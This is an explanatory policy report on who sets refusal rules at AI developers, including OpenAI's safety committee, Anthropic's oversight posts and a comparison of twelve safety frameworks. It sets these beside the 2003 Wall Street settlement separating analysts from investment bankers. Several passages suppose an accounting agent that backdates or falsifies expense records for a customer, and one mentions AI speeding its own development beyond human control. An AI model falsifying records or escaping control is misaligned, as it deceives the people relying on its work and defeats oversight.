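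The rule also covers all the work of the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board. The committee can review OpenAI's development of its technology and stop the release of a product, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported from the Delaware attorney general's statement. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds a condition to limit overlap between the boards. Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.

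These terms might cover everyday refusal policy, since the memorandum refers broadly to safety and security issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise". A rule on whether ChatGPT explains how to make a poison would surely qualify, but a rule about the dates on expense reports is more doubtful because the harm is financial.

A bigger obstacle is that the rule binds directors, who don't make most decisions about refusals. Engineers who add training conversations and product managers who switch off a filter for one account aren't directors, so they may consider revenue freely. A refusal rule would come under the mission-only test if it reached the board or the committee, most likely as part of a decision about a whole new model.

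Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the committee in September 2026, describes its job as overseeing risk management at OpenAI (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). He is mainly concerned that AI could speed up its own development until people permanently lose control of it, so he has good reason to spend little time on bookkeeping agents.

Some critics doubt that the nonprofit will use its powers even on the largest questions. Weissman, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer in October 2025, called its control "illusory," saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. OpenAI did not answer CalMatters' request for details of how it would protect the foundation's independence. The committee might still act under the new terms, which give it a clearer legal duty. But stopping a release is a crude way to correct a refusal rule,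 and the committee would have to learn about the problem first.

Employees have places to complain. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in October 2026 after OpenAI had dismissed them, was addressed to three bodies that oversee safety: the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Someone who believed that a sales target had influenced a refusal rule could write to the same three, though it is unclear which of them would consider the complaint its responsibility.

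### Advertising and answers

When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers, and not let them influence the answers. This promise is about what the user sees, so OpenAI could keep it even if the people who sell advertising and the people who train the model reported to the same manager.

The promise helps guard against an answer that favors an advertiser's running shoes. It would not help with the accounting agent, where the customer pays for the model's work directly and wants that work to change. Advertising might also lead a developer to make its chatbot refuse more requests, because many brands dislike appearing beside violent or sexual material.

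### Who decides at Anthropic

Amanda Askell, a philosopher who heads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, led the writing of the constitution that the company published in January 2026. Naming the writers lets outsiders see whose judgment shaped the document and gives the writers a personal reputation to protect. It doesn't show who can overrule them, or who decides the more detailed guidelines that Anthropic uses in training.

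Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its policy on catastrophic risks. Under the May 2025 version of that policy, the officer had to approve decisions to train or deploy the models it covered, and reviewed major contracts for consistency with it. In either company's published arrangements, this review is the closest equivalent to a standing check on customer exceptions. But it checked only for conflicts with that policy, so a contract that let an agent falsify expense records could have passed. Anthropic gave the job in 2024 to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and one of its founders. A founder has enough standing to refuse colleagues in sales, but also has a large personal stake in the company's value.

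Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust sits above the managers. In 2023 the company described it as a body of people with no financial stake in Anthropic and the power to choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. The trustees are therefore more independent of revenue than anyone on the staff. But they influence refusals very indirectly, because they choose directors, who oversee executives, who manage the people who write the rules. OpenAI's committee has more direct power, since it can stop a particular release.

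### How twelve companies' safety policies compare

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. The researchers, who work for the organization SaferAI, examined twelve companies' written plans for managing catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted biological weapons. They scored each plan on 65 criteria based on standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a plan could score from 0%, if it did not mention the practice, to 100%, if it described the practice in exemplary detail. One researcher first assessed governance, another scored the remaining areas, and two more reviewed all the results.

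| Company | Overall score | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |

The governance score covers who makes decisions, who challenges them and who audits the result. One criterion is whether the company has an executive whose job is to manage risk. Anthropic scored 75% because it described such a post in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role, and the median was 0%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors, who check whether staff follow the company's rules.

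Stelling and colleagues point out that other industries use such posts partly to keep commercial pressure from overriding safety. Their results suggest that most AI developers either lack these posts or haven't publicly committed to them. The researchers could not tell which, because they examined only the companies' policies, not their practices. A company with good practices but a sparse policy would therefore score badly. Companies can also fail to follow their policies. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its own policy had promised. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its policy, so G42's third place overall deserves some caution.

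A developer could score 75% on governance by copying the best practices already in use among the twelve companies, whose median score is 20%. This gap is wider than in any other area the researchers scored, probably because it is much easier to copy an audit department from banking than a method for predicting what a new model will do.

These policies do little to show who decides on refusals at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, because they cover catastrophes and not ordinary refusal rules. Even for catastrophes, most of the twelve companies leave it unclear who makes the final decision or who can veto it, and they use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. An employee at one of these companies who wanted to stop a model from backdating records could not learn from the policy whose approval to seek.

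## What did the 2003 Wall Street research settlement separate?

Large investment banks employ research analysts, who study companies and advise investors on whether to buy their shares. The same banks employ investment bankers, who earn fees from those companies by selling new shares for them or arranging mergers. A company that dislikes an analyst's rating of its shares can take its banking business elsewhere, much as an AI developer's customer can threaten to leave over a refusal. In 2003 a US court ordered ten banks to separate the two departments. The rules, set out in a 20-page document called Addendum A, cover who may manage, pay and talk to analysts. They are far more detailed than anything AI developers have published about their behavior-policy teams.

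### Public praise and private scorn

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, sued the ten banks and two of their best-known analysts in April 2003. According to the SEC's *Complaint* against Henry Blodget, who led Merrill Lynch's research on internet companies, the internet advertising company GoTo.com hired Merrill to raise money for a European subsidiary. Merrill began covering GoTo's shares in connection with that job.

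Merrill gave each stock two scores from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell), one for the next 12 months and one for the longer term. A junior analyst favored a 3-2 for GoTo and told the banker responsible for the company that "the whole idea that we are independent from banking is a big lie". Research managers also wanted a 3-2, but the bankers expected a 3-1, which Merrill published in January 2001. The same day, Blodget replied "nothin" when a client asked him what was interesting about GoTo except banking fees.

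Banking interests could evidently lower a rating as well as raise it. In May GoTo's executives told Merrill that they were leaning toward another bank for their next share sale. A few hours later an analyst sent a draft downgrade to Blodget, who replied "beautiful", followed by an obscenity about GoTo. Merrill published the downgrade on June 6, the morning GoTo announced the sale without Merrill among its underwriters.

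Merrill already had a written rule against showing bankers unpublished ratings, but Blodget wrote in July 2001 that he had only just learned what the rule was. Merrill also considered banking work when it judged its analysts. In November 2000, research managers asked all of its stock analysts to list their contributions to investment banking, and Blodget listed more than 52 completed or potential deals.

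Jack Grubman covered telecommunications companies for Salomon Smith Barney, part of Citigroup. According to the SEC's *Complaint* against him, Salomon earned more than $790 million in banking fees from those companies between 1999 and 2001 and paid Grubman over $48 million. On February 21, 2001, Salomon repeated its "buy" rating on Focal, a network company, with a target price about twice the share price. The same day, Grubman called Focal a pig in an email to two bankers and wrote that it should be rated a 4, or "underperform".

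Two months later, after another company in the sector went bankrupt, Grubman wanted to downgrade six stocks. The head of investment banking told him not to, because downgrades would anger the companies and hurt the bank's business. Grubman downgraded the first in June and the last two in November, and then only to neutral.

Salomon's bankers scored its analysts every year, and in 2000 they ranked Grubman first. The brokers who sold shares to ordinary investors ranked him last that year and the next, and hundreds of them sent in negative comments. Grubman wrote that he never worried much about reviews, considering how much trading and banking revenue he brought in.

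The banks and both analysts settled without admitting or denying the charges, and a judge approved the terms in October 2003. The $894 million total consists of penalties and disgorgement (giving up improper gains), according to the SEC's *Federal Court Approves Global Research Analyst Settlement*. It includes $15 million from Grubman, $4 million from Blodget, and $100 million that Merrill had already paid in a settlement with the states. The often-quoted $1.4 billion figure also includes $432.5 million for independent research and $80 million for investor education.

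Senator Richard Shelby doubted that these sums would deter anyone. At a May 2003 hearing, recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *The Impact of the Global Settlement* (2004), he pointed out that Citigroup was paying $400 million after earning $10.5 billion from investment banking in three years. SEC chairman Donaldson told the same hearing that the changes to how the banks were organized were arguably more significant than the money (*Testimony Concerning Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2003).

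### Managers, budgets and pay

The State of Maine's copy of *Addendum A* is the version that Salomon accepted. Its first clause bars research from reporting to or through investment banking, even indirectly, so a banker can't direct or fire an analyst. The heads of the two departments may share a superior only if that person has "no direct responsibility for Investment Banking". This allows the chief executive of the whole bank to oversee both departments, but not an executive who runs investment banking.

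The exception is hard to avoid, since every firm has somebody at the top, but it leaves room for the kind of pressure the SEC described at Salomon. In 1999 Sanford Weill, Citigroup's chairman and co-chief executive, asked Grubman to take a "fresh look" at AT&T, where Weill sat on the board. Grubman raised his rating from neutral to buy, and AT&T then chose Salomon as a lead underwriter for a share sale that earned the bank $63 million. Grubman later said privately that he had raised the rating to get his children into a selective preschool, for which he had sought Weill's help. Because the request came from Weill, separate reporting lines below him would not have prevented this.

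Addendum A also protects the research budget. Senior managers set it without input from bankers or regard to investment banking revenue, though they may consider the whole firm's results. The audit committee of the parent company's board reviews the process each year. So a bank can't openly shrink a research team because the team's downgrades lost the bank deals.

The budget clause doesn't give research an income of its own. Merrill's research department was not a profit center, and other departments, including investment banking, funded it. Shelby thought this would keep causing conflicts of interest as long as research and investment banking belonged to the same firm.

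The pay rules go further than those the stock exchanges adopted in 2002, which stopped banks from tying an analyst's pay to particular deals. Under Addendum A, pay may not depend directly or indirectly on investment banking revenue, and bankers have no say in it. Pay may still reflect the whole firm's results, which leaves analysts with a weaker incentive to favor banking clients. The $63 million from AT&T was about 0.6% of Citigroup's investment banking revenue in those three years, and a smaller share of its total revenue, so one friendly rating would hardly change the analyst's bonus. But analysts still gain when the whole bank has a good year, which may be due in large part to investment banking.

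The bank must also base a "significant portion" of a lead analyst's pay on the quality and accuracy of the research. It can compare the analyst's ratings, price targets and forecasts with those of other firms and with market indexes. This research is easier to check than most professional judgments because anyone can see a year later whether a stock rated "buy" has risen. The rule gives analysts a personal reason to resist pressure, which the ban on banking-related pay does not do because it only removes a reason to give in.

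Managers have to write down the criteria for analysts' pay in advance and record the basis for each decision. A committee of the parent company's board reviews the process annually. A manager who wanted to reward an analyst for pleasing a client would have to record a false reason.

A separate clause bars bankers from evaluating analysts or contributing to their evaluations. This rule would have eliminated the scores that ranked Grubman first. Evaluations can influence people even when no one gives them an order. In 2001 an analyst at Credit Suisse First Boston, another of the ten banks, complained of "unwritten rules" that the bankers had imposed to keep corporate clients happy. The analyst had "learned" to adapt to them, according to an email that Donaldson quoted to the senators.

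Sales staff, who sell shares to investors, may by contrast still help to assess the quality of research. At Salomon, the brokers had been right about Grubman when the bankers were not. Addendum A therefore separates analysts from investment banking but keeps them in contact with sales, which also brings in revenue. This can be defended, because investors who lose money on bad research complain to their brokers. But brokers earn commissions when customers trade, and the ban on revenue-linked pay covers only investment banking. Grubman had boasted of $300 million in trading commissions as well as his banking revenue.

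### Which companies analysts write about

A bank can please a company just by having an analyst cover it. Blodget described his team's work on one company, LifeMinders, as "coverage for future banking". Addendum A bars bankers from taking any part in the decision to start or stop covering a particular company, and it bars the people who make that decision from considering banking revenue.

The bank may still choose whole categories of companies to cover, such as all the companies whose shares it has underwritten. A company that hires the bank to sell its shares can therefore expect an analyst to write about it. But the bank can't make a special coverage decision for one client or promise anything about the rating.

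A bank can also hide bad news by dropping coverage of a company. Grubman's team never rated a stock "sell" in the three years the SEC examined, and it usually stopped covering companies it would otherwise have rated below neutral. Under Addendum A, a bank that drops coverage must publish a final report that says so and gives the reason. The report should be comparable to earlier ones, so a bank can't normally replace a downgrade with a one-line notice.

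Analysts can no longer help win banking business. They can't attend pitches, where bankers compete for a company's business, or otherwise communicate with a company to solicit it. A company can reasonably take an analyst's presence at a pitch as a hint about the rating it will get. Helping to win business also took time away from research. In one week in March 1999, Blodget's schedule was 85% banking and 15% research.

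Once the bank has won the job, analysts can't take part in roadshows, where a company and its bankers present new shares to investors. Bankers also can't direct analysts to market the deal.

Research must also have an oversight committee of research managers and possibly others, but no bankers. The committee reviews every rating change, beforehand where practicable, and large changes in price targets. It also periodically reviews existing reports to see whether a rating should change. In April 2001, such a committee could have asked why Salomon still recommended six companies that its own analyst wanted to downgrade. The periodic reviews matter because the pressure on Grubman was mostly to leave ratings unchanged, and a committee that reviewed only proposed changes would not have examined those ratings.

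### When analysts and bankers may talk

Addendum A to the settlement requires the bank to physically separate its research and investment banking departments, so that information doesn't pass between them even by accident. It also bans communication between them, with a list of exceptions. When regulators announced the settlement, Dick Grasso, the head of the New York Stock Exchange, made a more absolute promise that bankers and analysts "shall never cross", as quoted in the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003).

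| Permitted contact | Condition |
|---|---|
| Bankers ask what an analyst thinks of a proposed deal, a possible client or the market | Through research management, or with legal or compliance staff present |
| An analyst tells bankers about trends in an industry | As above, and only the kind of thing the analyst might tell investors |
| An analyst advises the committee that reviews a proposed deal | The deal's bankers may attend, but the analyst must also have a chance to speak without them |
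| An analyst helps check that the documents for a share sale disclose enough | A lawyer or compliance officer is present when the analyst's findings go to bankers |
| An analyst advises the staff who price and structure share sales | Only after the bank has won the job, or for a block trade or similar deal |
| Both departments discuss a legal or compliance question | Legal or compliance staff are present |
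| Both attend a large conference or a general company meeting | They do nothing there that other clauses forbid |
| They talk about something unrelated to banking or research | None |

The exceptions exist because some of the contact had been useful. Analysts at Merrill and Salomon had vetoed deals they couldn't support. If bankers never heard from analysts, a bank might sell investors shares in a company that its own analyst considered worthless. The SEC wanted the analyst to remain a gatekeeper but not act as a "marketer or cheerleader", according to its *Statement Regarding Global Settlement Related to Analyst Conflicts of Interest* (2003).

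One exception covers the committee that reviews deals. Its members need to hear the analyst's objections, and the bankers on the deal need a chance to answer them. But an analyst may hold back in front of colleagues whose fees are at stake, so the committee must also give the analyst a chance to speak privately.

Chaperoning requires a lawyer or compliance officer to be present when bankers and analysts talk. A banker can still ask about a company, but asking for a better rating becomes risky. The chaperone can only police what people say, however, and even an innocent question about a client reminds the analyst that the client matters. Addendum A partly addresses this by barring anyone from using these conversations to have analysts identify potential deals.

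Research must have its own legal and compliance staff, though they can belong to the bank's general legal department. It matters whom the chaperone works for because analysts might otherwise have to take advice on what contact is allowed from lawyers who were also trying to complete the deal. State of Maine's *Weisel Add A*, the version for Thomas Weisel Partners, a bank that joined the settlement in 2004, lets research's lawyers do other work as long as none of it relates to investment banking.

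The exception for pricing share sales is the weakest. Once the bank has the job, an analyst can advise on the price without a chaperone and help explain the deal to the bank's sales force. That analyst may then be reluctant to tell investors a few weeks later that the price was too high. Regulators seem to have noticed this danger, because in 2004 they added conditions to the SEC's *Addendum A* for Deutsche Bank. When an analyst briefs ten or more salespeople about a deal, the briefing must be "fair and balanced", compliance staff must attend, and the bank must keep a written log.

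A general ban with exceptions also leaves people unsure about ordinary situations. Between September and December 2003, the banks' lawyers sent the SEC's staff five letters with questions about Addendum A, and the staff replied in November 2004 in the SEC's *Global Research Settlement* (2004). The lawyers asked, for example, whether analysts and bankers could both join social and athletic events at a conference, and the staff's answer even covered seating arrangements. Such questions were reasonable, because a bank under this kind of ban has to know whether a dinner that both attend counts as contact, although a securities law blog made fun of the exchange in *No Chaperone is Necessary!* (2004).

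### Pressure from everyone else

The clauses on managers, pay and contact mostly restrict investment bankers. But a chief executive, trader or salesperson might also want a better rating for a client. Two general clauses of Addendum A also cover pressure from these people.

The bank may not "knowingly do indirectly" what it can't do directly. For example, a banker who can't score an analyst also can't give a score to a sales manager to submit. "Knowingly" limits the clause, because the bank can say that the sales manager reached the same opinion independently.

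The bank must also have procedures to ensure that none of its people try to influence research to win or keep investment banking business. Anyone who learns of an attempt must report it immediately to the bank's legal or compliance staff. These procedures would have covered Weill's request for a fresh look at AT&T if he made it to win banking business, but that motive would be hard to prove from a request that mentions no fee and no rating. Accusing a chief executive would also be awkward, because the report would go to people who work for the bank.

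The duty to report is still useful when an employee receives a call like the one Grubman got from the head of investment banking. An analyst who reports the call is following instructions rather than choosing to make trouble for a powerful colleague, and anyone who overhears it and keeps quiet is breaking those instructions.

Addendum A's protections mainly cover written reports about the shares of US companies, or of foreign companies whose shares trade mainly in the United States. They don't cover reports on ordinary corporate bonds or recommendations that salespeople and traders write for their own customers. A bank could therefore separate its share analysts completely and still send customers biased advice from another department.

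### What investors received

The settlement also gave investors a way to judge the research for themselves. Every quarter, each bank had to publish a downloadable record of its analysts' ratings, price targets and earnings forecasts, with the responsible analyst's name and the date of each report. Donaldson expected private services to turn these data into report cards so that customers could compare banks.

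Publication makes the results of bankers' influence on analysts easier to see, but it doesn't block any route for that influence. From 1999 to 2001 Blodget never gave an internet stock a 4 or a 5, even as many of them collapsed, and a public table of his ratings would have made that obvious. The table would not have shown that he privately despised some of the stocks he recommended, and regulators needed his email to find that out.

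For five years, each bank also had to offer its customers free research from at least three independent firms at a time. These firms could not do investment banking. A consultant acceptable to the regulators chose them, so the bank couldn't pick firms that agreed with it. A broker who tried to sell a customer shares in a company the bank covered had to mention that independent research was available. The bank then printed its own rating and the independent ones on the trade confirmation and on the customer's regular statements.

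This reduced the harm that a biased rating could do, because a customer who saw "buy" from the bank and "sell" from an outsider had a reason to ask questions. It also limited what a bank could gain by dropping its coverage of a company, because the bank then had to make reasonable efforts to keep supplying independent research on that company for at least 18 months, within the five-year period. Institutions with $10 million or more invested received the notices only if they asked for them, presumably because they could find other opinions on their own.

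The rules on reporting lines, pay and contact had no fixed end date. The SEC expected to agree to changes after five years unless those changes would harm the public interest, and in December 2025 it consented to end the remaining duties, subject to court approval, according to the SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025).

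## Did the 2003 separation reduce bias, and what did it cost?

Research analysts tend to rate a company more favorably when their employer does business with it, a tendency researchers call affiliation bias. After the 2003 settlement, this bias shrank sharply at the banks that had to separate research from investment banking, but it persisted at other large banks, which followed weaker rules. The reforms also had drawbacks. Star analysts left investment banks' research departments at more than twice the earlier rate. Some critics also blame the settlement for a shortage of research on small companies, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

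### Measuring affiliation bias

*Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) provides the most direct test. It studies recommendations from 1998 to 2009 and compares the 12 sanctioned banks (the original ten and two that settled in 2004) with large banks that regulators had not sanctioned.

A favorable rating alone doesn't show bias, because a bank's client may really be a good investment. According to Larocque's summary of the paper, the researchers therefore compared each recommendation with the median recommendation of all the analysts covering the same stock, and called the difference the relative recommendation. They counted an analyst as affiliated if the analyst's employer had sold shares or bonds for the company or advised it on a merger. Earlier studies had looked mainly at share sales, so they could miss favors to a client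 that only issued bonds.

Suppose five analysts rate a stock from 1 (sell) to 5 (strong buy), and their ratings are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. The median is 3, so the analyst who gave the 5 has a relative recommendation of +2. If that analyst works for a bank that sold the company's bonds, the analyst is affiliated. One such rating isn't proof of bias, because the analyst may know the company best. But if affiliated analysts average +0.30 over thousands of ratings and unaffiliated analysts average +0.05, the gap of 0.25 is the affiliation bias. If it fell by 81%, about 0.05 would remain.

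This measure removes changes in mood that all analysts share. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed ten studies of the reforms in *Securities Research* (2012). One of the studies found that analysts at one point issued 35 buy recommendations for every sell, but only three for every sell by June 2003. Share prices had collapsed in the meantime, and the court did not approve the settlement until months later. A relative measure is unaffected by such a change if affiliated and unaffiliated analysts become gloomier together. But it can understate bias when most of the analysts covering a stock work for banks that do business with the company, because the median is then inflated too.

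Corwin and colleagues found strong bias at both sanctioned and unsanctioned banks before the 2003 settlement. Afterward, bias fell by as much as 81% at the sanctioned banks. At the others, affiliated analysts still gave clients more positive ratings and fewer negative ones. Many banks also switched from five possible ratings to three around this time, but the switch didn't explain the results.

The bias that remained at the sanctioned banks seems to have come from analysts employed before the settlement. Newer analysts showed none, and the bias disappeared by the end of the period as they replaced their longer-serving colleagues. At the other banks, both newer and longer-serving analysts favored clients.

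### Was it the punishment or the separation?

Corwin and colleagues infer that the settlement gave the sanctioned banks more to lose from biased research, and that the industry-wide rules were largely ineffective. According to GAO, from 2002 those rules barred bankers from supervising analysts or approving their reports, and barred banks from tying analysts' pay to particular deals. By 2005 they also banned analysts from pitches and roadshows, and banned retaliation against analysts who criticized a client. The unsanctioned banks were therefore supposed to have much of the same separation, but their analysts kept favoring clients.

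The sanctioned banks had stricter rules, such as physical separation, chaperoned conversations and a research budget that bankers couldn't influence. But they had also paid large penalties, and newspapers had published their employees' emails. Each bank had to hire an independent monitor to assess its new procedures, and later had to certify its own compliance. Because these things happened to the same banks at about the same time, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from separation and how much from fear of being caught again.

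Records of inspections and penalties offer a little more evidence. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, took ten disciplinary actions over conflicts between research and banking from 2005 to 2010. Five were against settlement banks, mostly for inadequate disclosure. Of the five against other firms, three were for letting bankers influence analysts' pay. These cases are few, but they suggest that some firms under the industry-wide rules were ignoring one of the most important ones. One settlement bank told examiners that for nearly nine months its electronic barrier had failed to block messages between analysts and bankers.

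The difference between old and new analysts is some evidence for the structural explanation. If fear were the main cause, it should have affected the older analysts at least as much, since they had lived through the scandal. The new analysts had never attended a pitch or earned a bonus from a deal, and Corwin and colleagues suggest that the banks' culture, hiring or training had changed. But fear might also have led banks to hire more cautious people. Older analysts also had past ratings to defend and friendships with executives to protect, and changing reporting lines would not remove those motives.

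A better test would use banks that separated the two departments without having been punished. SEC staff told GAO that other firms had voluntarily followed the settlement. Corwin and colleagues sorted banks by whether regulators had sanctioned them, so any volunteers in their sample would be in the unsanctioned group. Studying the volunteers on their own could show what separation achieves without the punishment.

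The volunteers would also be the closest parallel to an AI developer that chose to separate its behavior-policy team from sales, because such a developer would have paid no penalty and would have no outside monitor unless it hired one. The Wall Street evidence gives it reason to expect some benefit from strict separation, but much less reason to rely on a few written rules. The evidence also suggests that staff who are used to considering a customer's value may keep doing so for years after the rules change.

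### Where bias survived

An earlier study, *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009), had more mixed results. It compared the period before September 2002 with the period from then through 2004. After the reforms, affiliated analysts were no more likely than others to issue an optimistic recommendation, but they were still reluctant to issue a pessimistic one.

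This finding seems more favorable to the unsanctioned banks than the later study's. One likely reason is that Kadan and colleagues counted analysts as affiliated if their firms had recently underwritten a company's securities, while Corwin and colleagues also included merger advice. The earlier study also had only about two years of data from after the first reforms.

At Salomon, Jack Grubman had shown the same reluctance to criticize clients. An unjustified "buy" rating leaves a public record that can embarrass the analyst later, but few people notice a missing "sell". A behavior-policy team could show the same bias by never proposing a new restriction that a large customer would dislike.

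Evidence on mergers is also mixed. Wu, Wilson and Wu, in *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias*, studied analysts whose employers were advising a company on a merger. They compared the United States with countries where the settlement had no direct effect, which helps rule out worldwide changes in analysts' optimism. These analysts' extra optimism in the 180 days around a merger announcement fell significantly more in the United States than elsewhere. But the results were mixed for the 90 days before the announcement, which matter because an analyst's praise can still help the bank please a client while the deal is being prepared.

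Some bias may also have moved to "top picks", a kind of recommendation that the rules didn't single out. After the settlement, many analysts began to give this label to a few of their favorite stocks. *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) describes a study of 3,563 top picks by 113 brokerage firms between 1999 and 2016. These picks attracted more attention from investors and the press than ordinary buy recommendations.

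The working paper *Who Benefits from Analyst "Top Picks"?* found that top picks were more likely to be investment banking clients. They were also better investments than ordinary buy recommendations, so the label wasn't just advertising for clients. But retail investors, unlike institutions, couldn't tell good picks from bad ones. They were therefore still the easiest to mislead, although the settlement was meant mainly to protect them.

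The settlement may even have strengthened a different conflict of interest, which arises when analysts hope to work for a company they cover. In *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2017) compared each analyst's earnings forecasts for banks that had research departments, and so could one day hire the analyst, with the same analyst's forecasts for banks that didn't. The results therefore can't simply reflect differences between analysts. The researchers used analysts at the top banks, who had less reason to move, only as a benchmark.

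Analysts began the year with relatively optimistic forecasts for banks that might hire them, then ended it with relatively pessimistic ones. A low final forecast helps the bank because it can then announce earnings that beat expectations. This pattern became stronger after the settlement. Analysts who made these low final forecasts were also more likely to move to a more prestigious firm.

Horton and colleagues explain the result by arguing that the settlement reduced research budgets and made good jobs scarcer. Other changes in the job market could have contributed, but the result shows a limit of separation within a company. Even if a developer stops its sales staff from rewarding members of the behavior-policy team, it can't easily stop a large customer from offering them jobs.

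### The departure of star analysts

*Regulations and brain drain* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2019) identifies star analysts by the annual ranking in the magazine *Institutional Investor*, which is based on investors' votes. The share of investment banks' star analysts who stopped writing research for banks' and brokers' clients rose from 5.1% before the reforms to 11.8% afterward. Of those who left, the share who went to hedge funds, private equity or venture capital rose from 24.1% to 31.1%. Such firms keep research for their own investment decisions, so other investors no longer saw the work of the analysts who moved there.

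Lower pay is the obvious explanation for the departures. At one leading bank, analysts' median bonus fell from about $940,000 in 2001 to $450,000 in 2005, while their base salary stayed at around $175,000. Bonuses would probably have fallen anyway after the dot-com boom, but Li and colleagues have good evidence that the reforms mattered. The increase in departures remained after they adjusted for the fall in banking revenue and for investors' mood. Stars were more likely to leave if they covered industries that had generated a lot of investment banking work. At firms with little or no investment banking, stars didn't become more likely to leave.

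This evidence doesn't separate the settlement's effects from those of the industry-wide rules, which also restricted pay. It does show that people who lost banking-related bonuses left more often. OpenAI's job notices for the staff who set refusal policy mention no sales bonuses, so banning such bonuses might cost those staff little. Restricting their equity could have an effect more like the one on Wall Street, with more of them leaving.

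Investors may have lost useful information when the stars left. The departing stars' changes to forecasts and recommendations had moved share prices more than changes by their replacements or by other analysts covering the same companies. That suggests the stars knew more, though investors may also react strongly to a famous name. Kadan and colleagues likewise found that recommendations became less informative overall, even though optimistic ones became more informative. An official at an institutional money manager told GAO that research was now "more independent but not necessarily better".

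According to Mahaney-Walter's *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures* (2015), a Wharton dissertation, banks that lost star analysts in an industry then won less work selling shares for companies in that industry. Companies that went public through those banks also paid more for capital, especially if they were hard to value.

The lost market share hurt the banks, but it isn't clear that it hurt the public. Companies had been choosing banks partly for their analysts, which helped create the conflict. The higher cost of capital is a more serious objection, since it may have made it harder for honest companies to raise money.

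### Did the settlement reduce research on small companies?

SEC Commissioner Uyeda, in *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), blames the settlement at least partly for a decline in research since 2004, particularly on small and medium-sized companies. The American Securities Association, a trade group, goes further in *Revisiting SEC's Global Research Analyst Settlement Will Help Make IPOs Great Again* (2025), calling the decline "directly tied" to the settlement's unintended consequences.

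The separation may have made small companies less profitable for banks to cover. Before 2003, a bank could pay an analyst to cover a small company in the hope of earning fees from it later. Once banking revenue could no longer justify that expense, research had to cover its costs in other ways, such as trading commissions, which are limited for small companies because investors trade relatively few of their shares. Horton and colleagues cite earlier research finding that investment banks cut their spending on share research by more than 40% from its 2000 level, and the number of analysts by 15% to 20%.

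But 2000 was the height of a boom, so some of those cuts would have come without any settlement. Uyeda also mentions European and British regulations that now complicate the sale of research. The settlement bound only 12 banks, several of which no longer exist as separate firms. If the settlement was the main cause, those banks should have dropped small companies faster than their competitors did, but Uyeda doesn't offer that comparison.

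Robert Cook, who heads FINRA, is more cautious in *Time to Move On*. He wanted the settlement to end, yet he attributes the decline in coverage to "a variety of factors". Some of the lost coverage probably had little value, since banks had covered some companies mainly to win their business. The settlement may well have contributed to the shortage, but the claim that it was the main cause is unproven.

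### From the settlement to Rule 2241

The banks tried to end the restrictions long before 2025. In 2009 they wanted to terminate the settlement completely, but the SEC didn't agree, as Cydney Posner reported for the law firm Cooley. The banks and the SEC instead asked the court to remove many of the clauses that industry-wide rules already covered.

In March 2010 the court accepted every proposed change except one, which would have let analysts and bankers discuss industry trends without a chaperone. Both the banks and their regulator were willing to allow this, but the judge found the idea "counterintuitive" and thought it would undermine the separation. Analysts and bankers also still had to be physically separated and to have a chaperone when they discussed possible deals, and bankers still could not have input into research budgets.

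This left two sets of rules for firms doing the same work. GAO recommended in 2012 that the SEC formally assess whether the remaining settlement terms should apply to all firms. FINRA officials worried about the cost to small firms that had done nothing wrong.

In 2015 FINRA adopted Rule 2241, which covers the former settlement banks and more than 250 other firms. According to Cook, bankers may not review draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay. Analysts may not solicit banking business or be paid based on their contribution to it. Firms must also have information barriers that are "reasonably designed" to protect analysts, but can decide when a chaperone is necessary.

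The new rule is broader than the settlement in some respects. It requires firms to manage any important conflict that affects research, including conflicts that don't involve investment banking. A companion rule covers research on bonds, which the settlement largely left out.

The Toys R Us cases had shown in 2014 how both earlier systems could fail. Several banks were competing to sell shares for the toy retailer, and FINRA disciplined firms whose analysts had improperly helped to solicit the work. These firms included banks from the 2003 settlement and at least one outside it. Analysts had been banned from soliciting such business for about a decade, but the firms broke the ban when a valuable contract was at stake.

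### The dispute over the settlement's end

By 2025 the banks were complaining that the settlement blocked harmless contact. According to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025), their examples included a banker listening silently to an analyst's call with a company's managers and a banker telling an analyst that an investor wanted an introduction. Passing on the investor's request seems harmless. Listening to the call is less obviously so, because an analyst might ask gentler questions when a banker who wants the company's business is listening.

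The banks filed their motions in June and December 2025. The SEC consented that December, partly because of Rule 2241, and the court has since approved the change, according to Cook. In *SEC Agrees to Terminate Remaining Undertakings Under the Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), Simpson Thacher expected a limited practical effect because the newer rule contains many of the same obligations.

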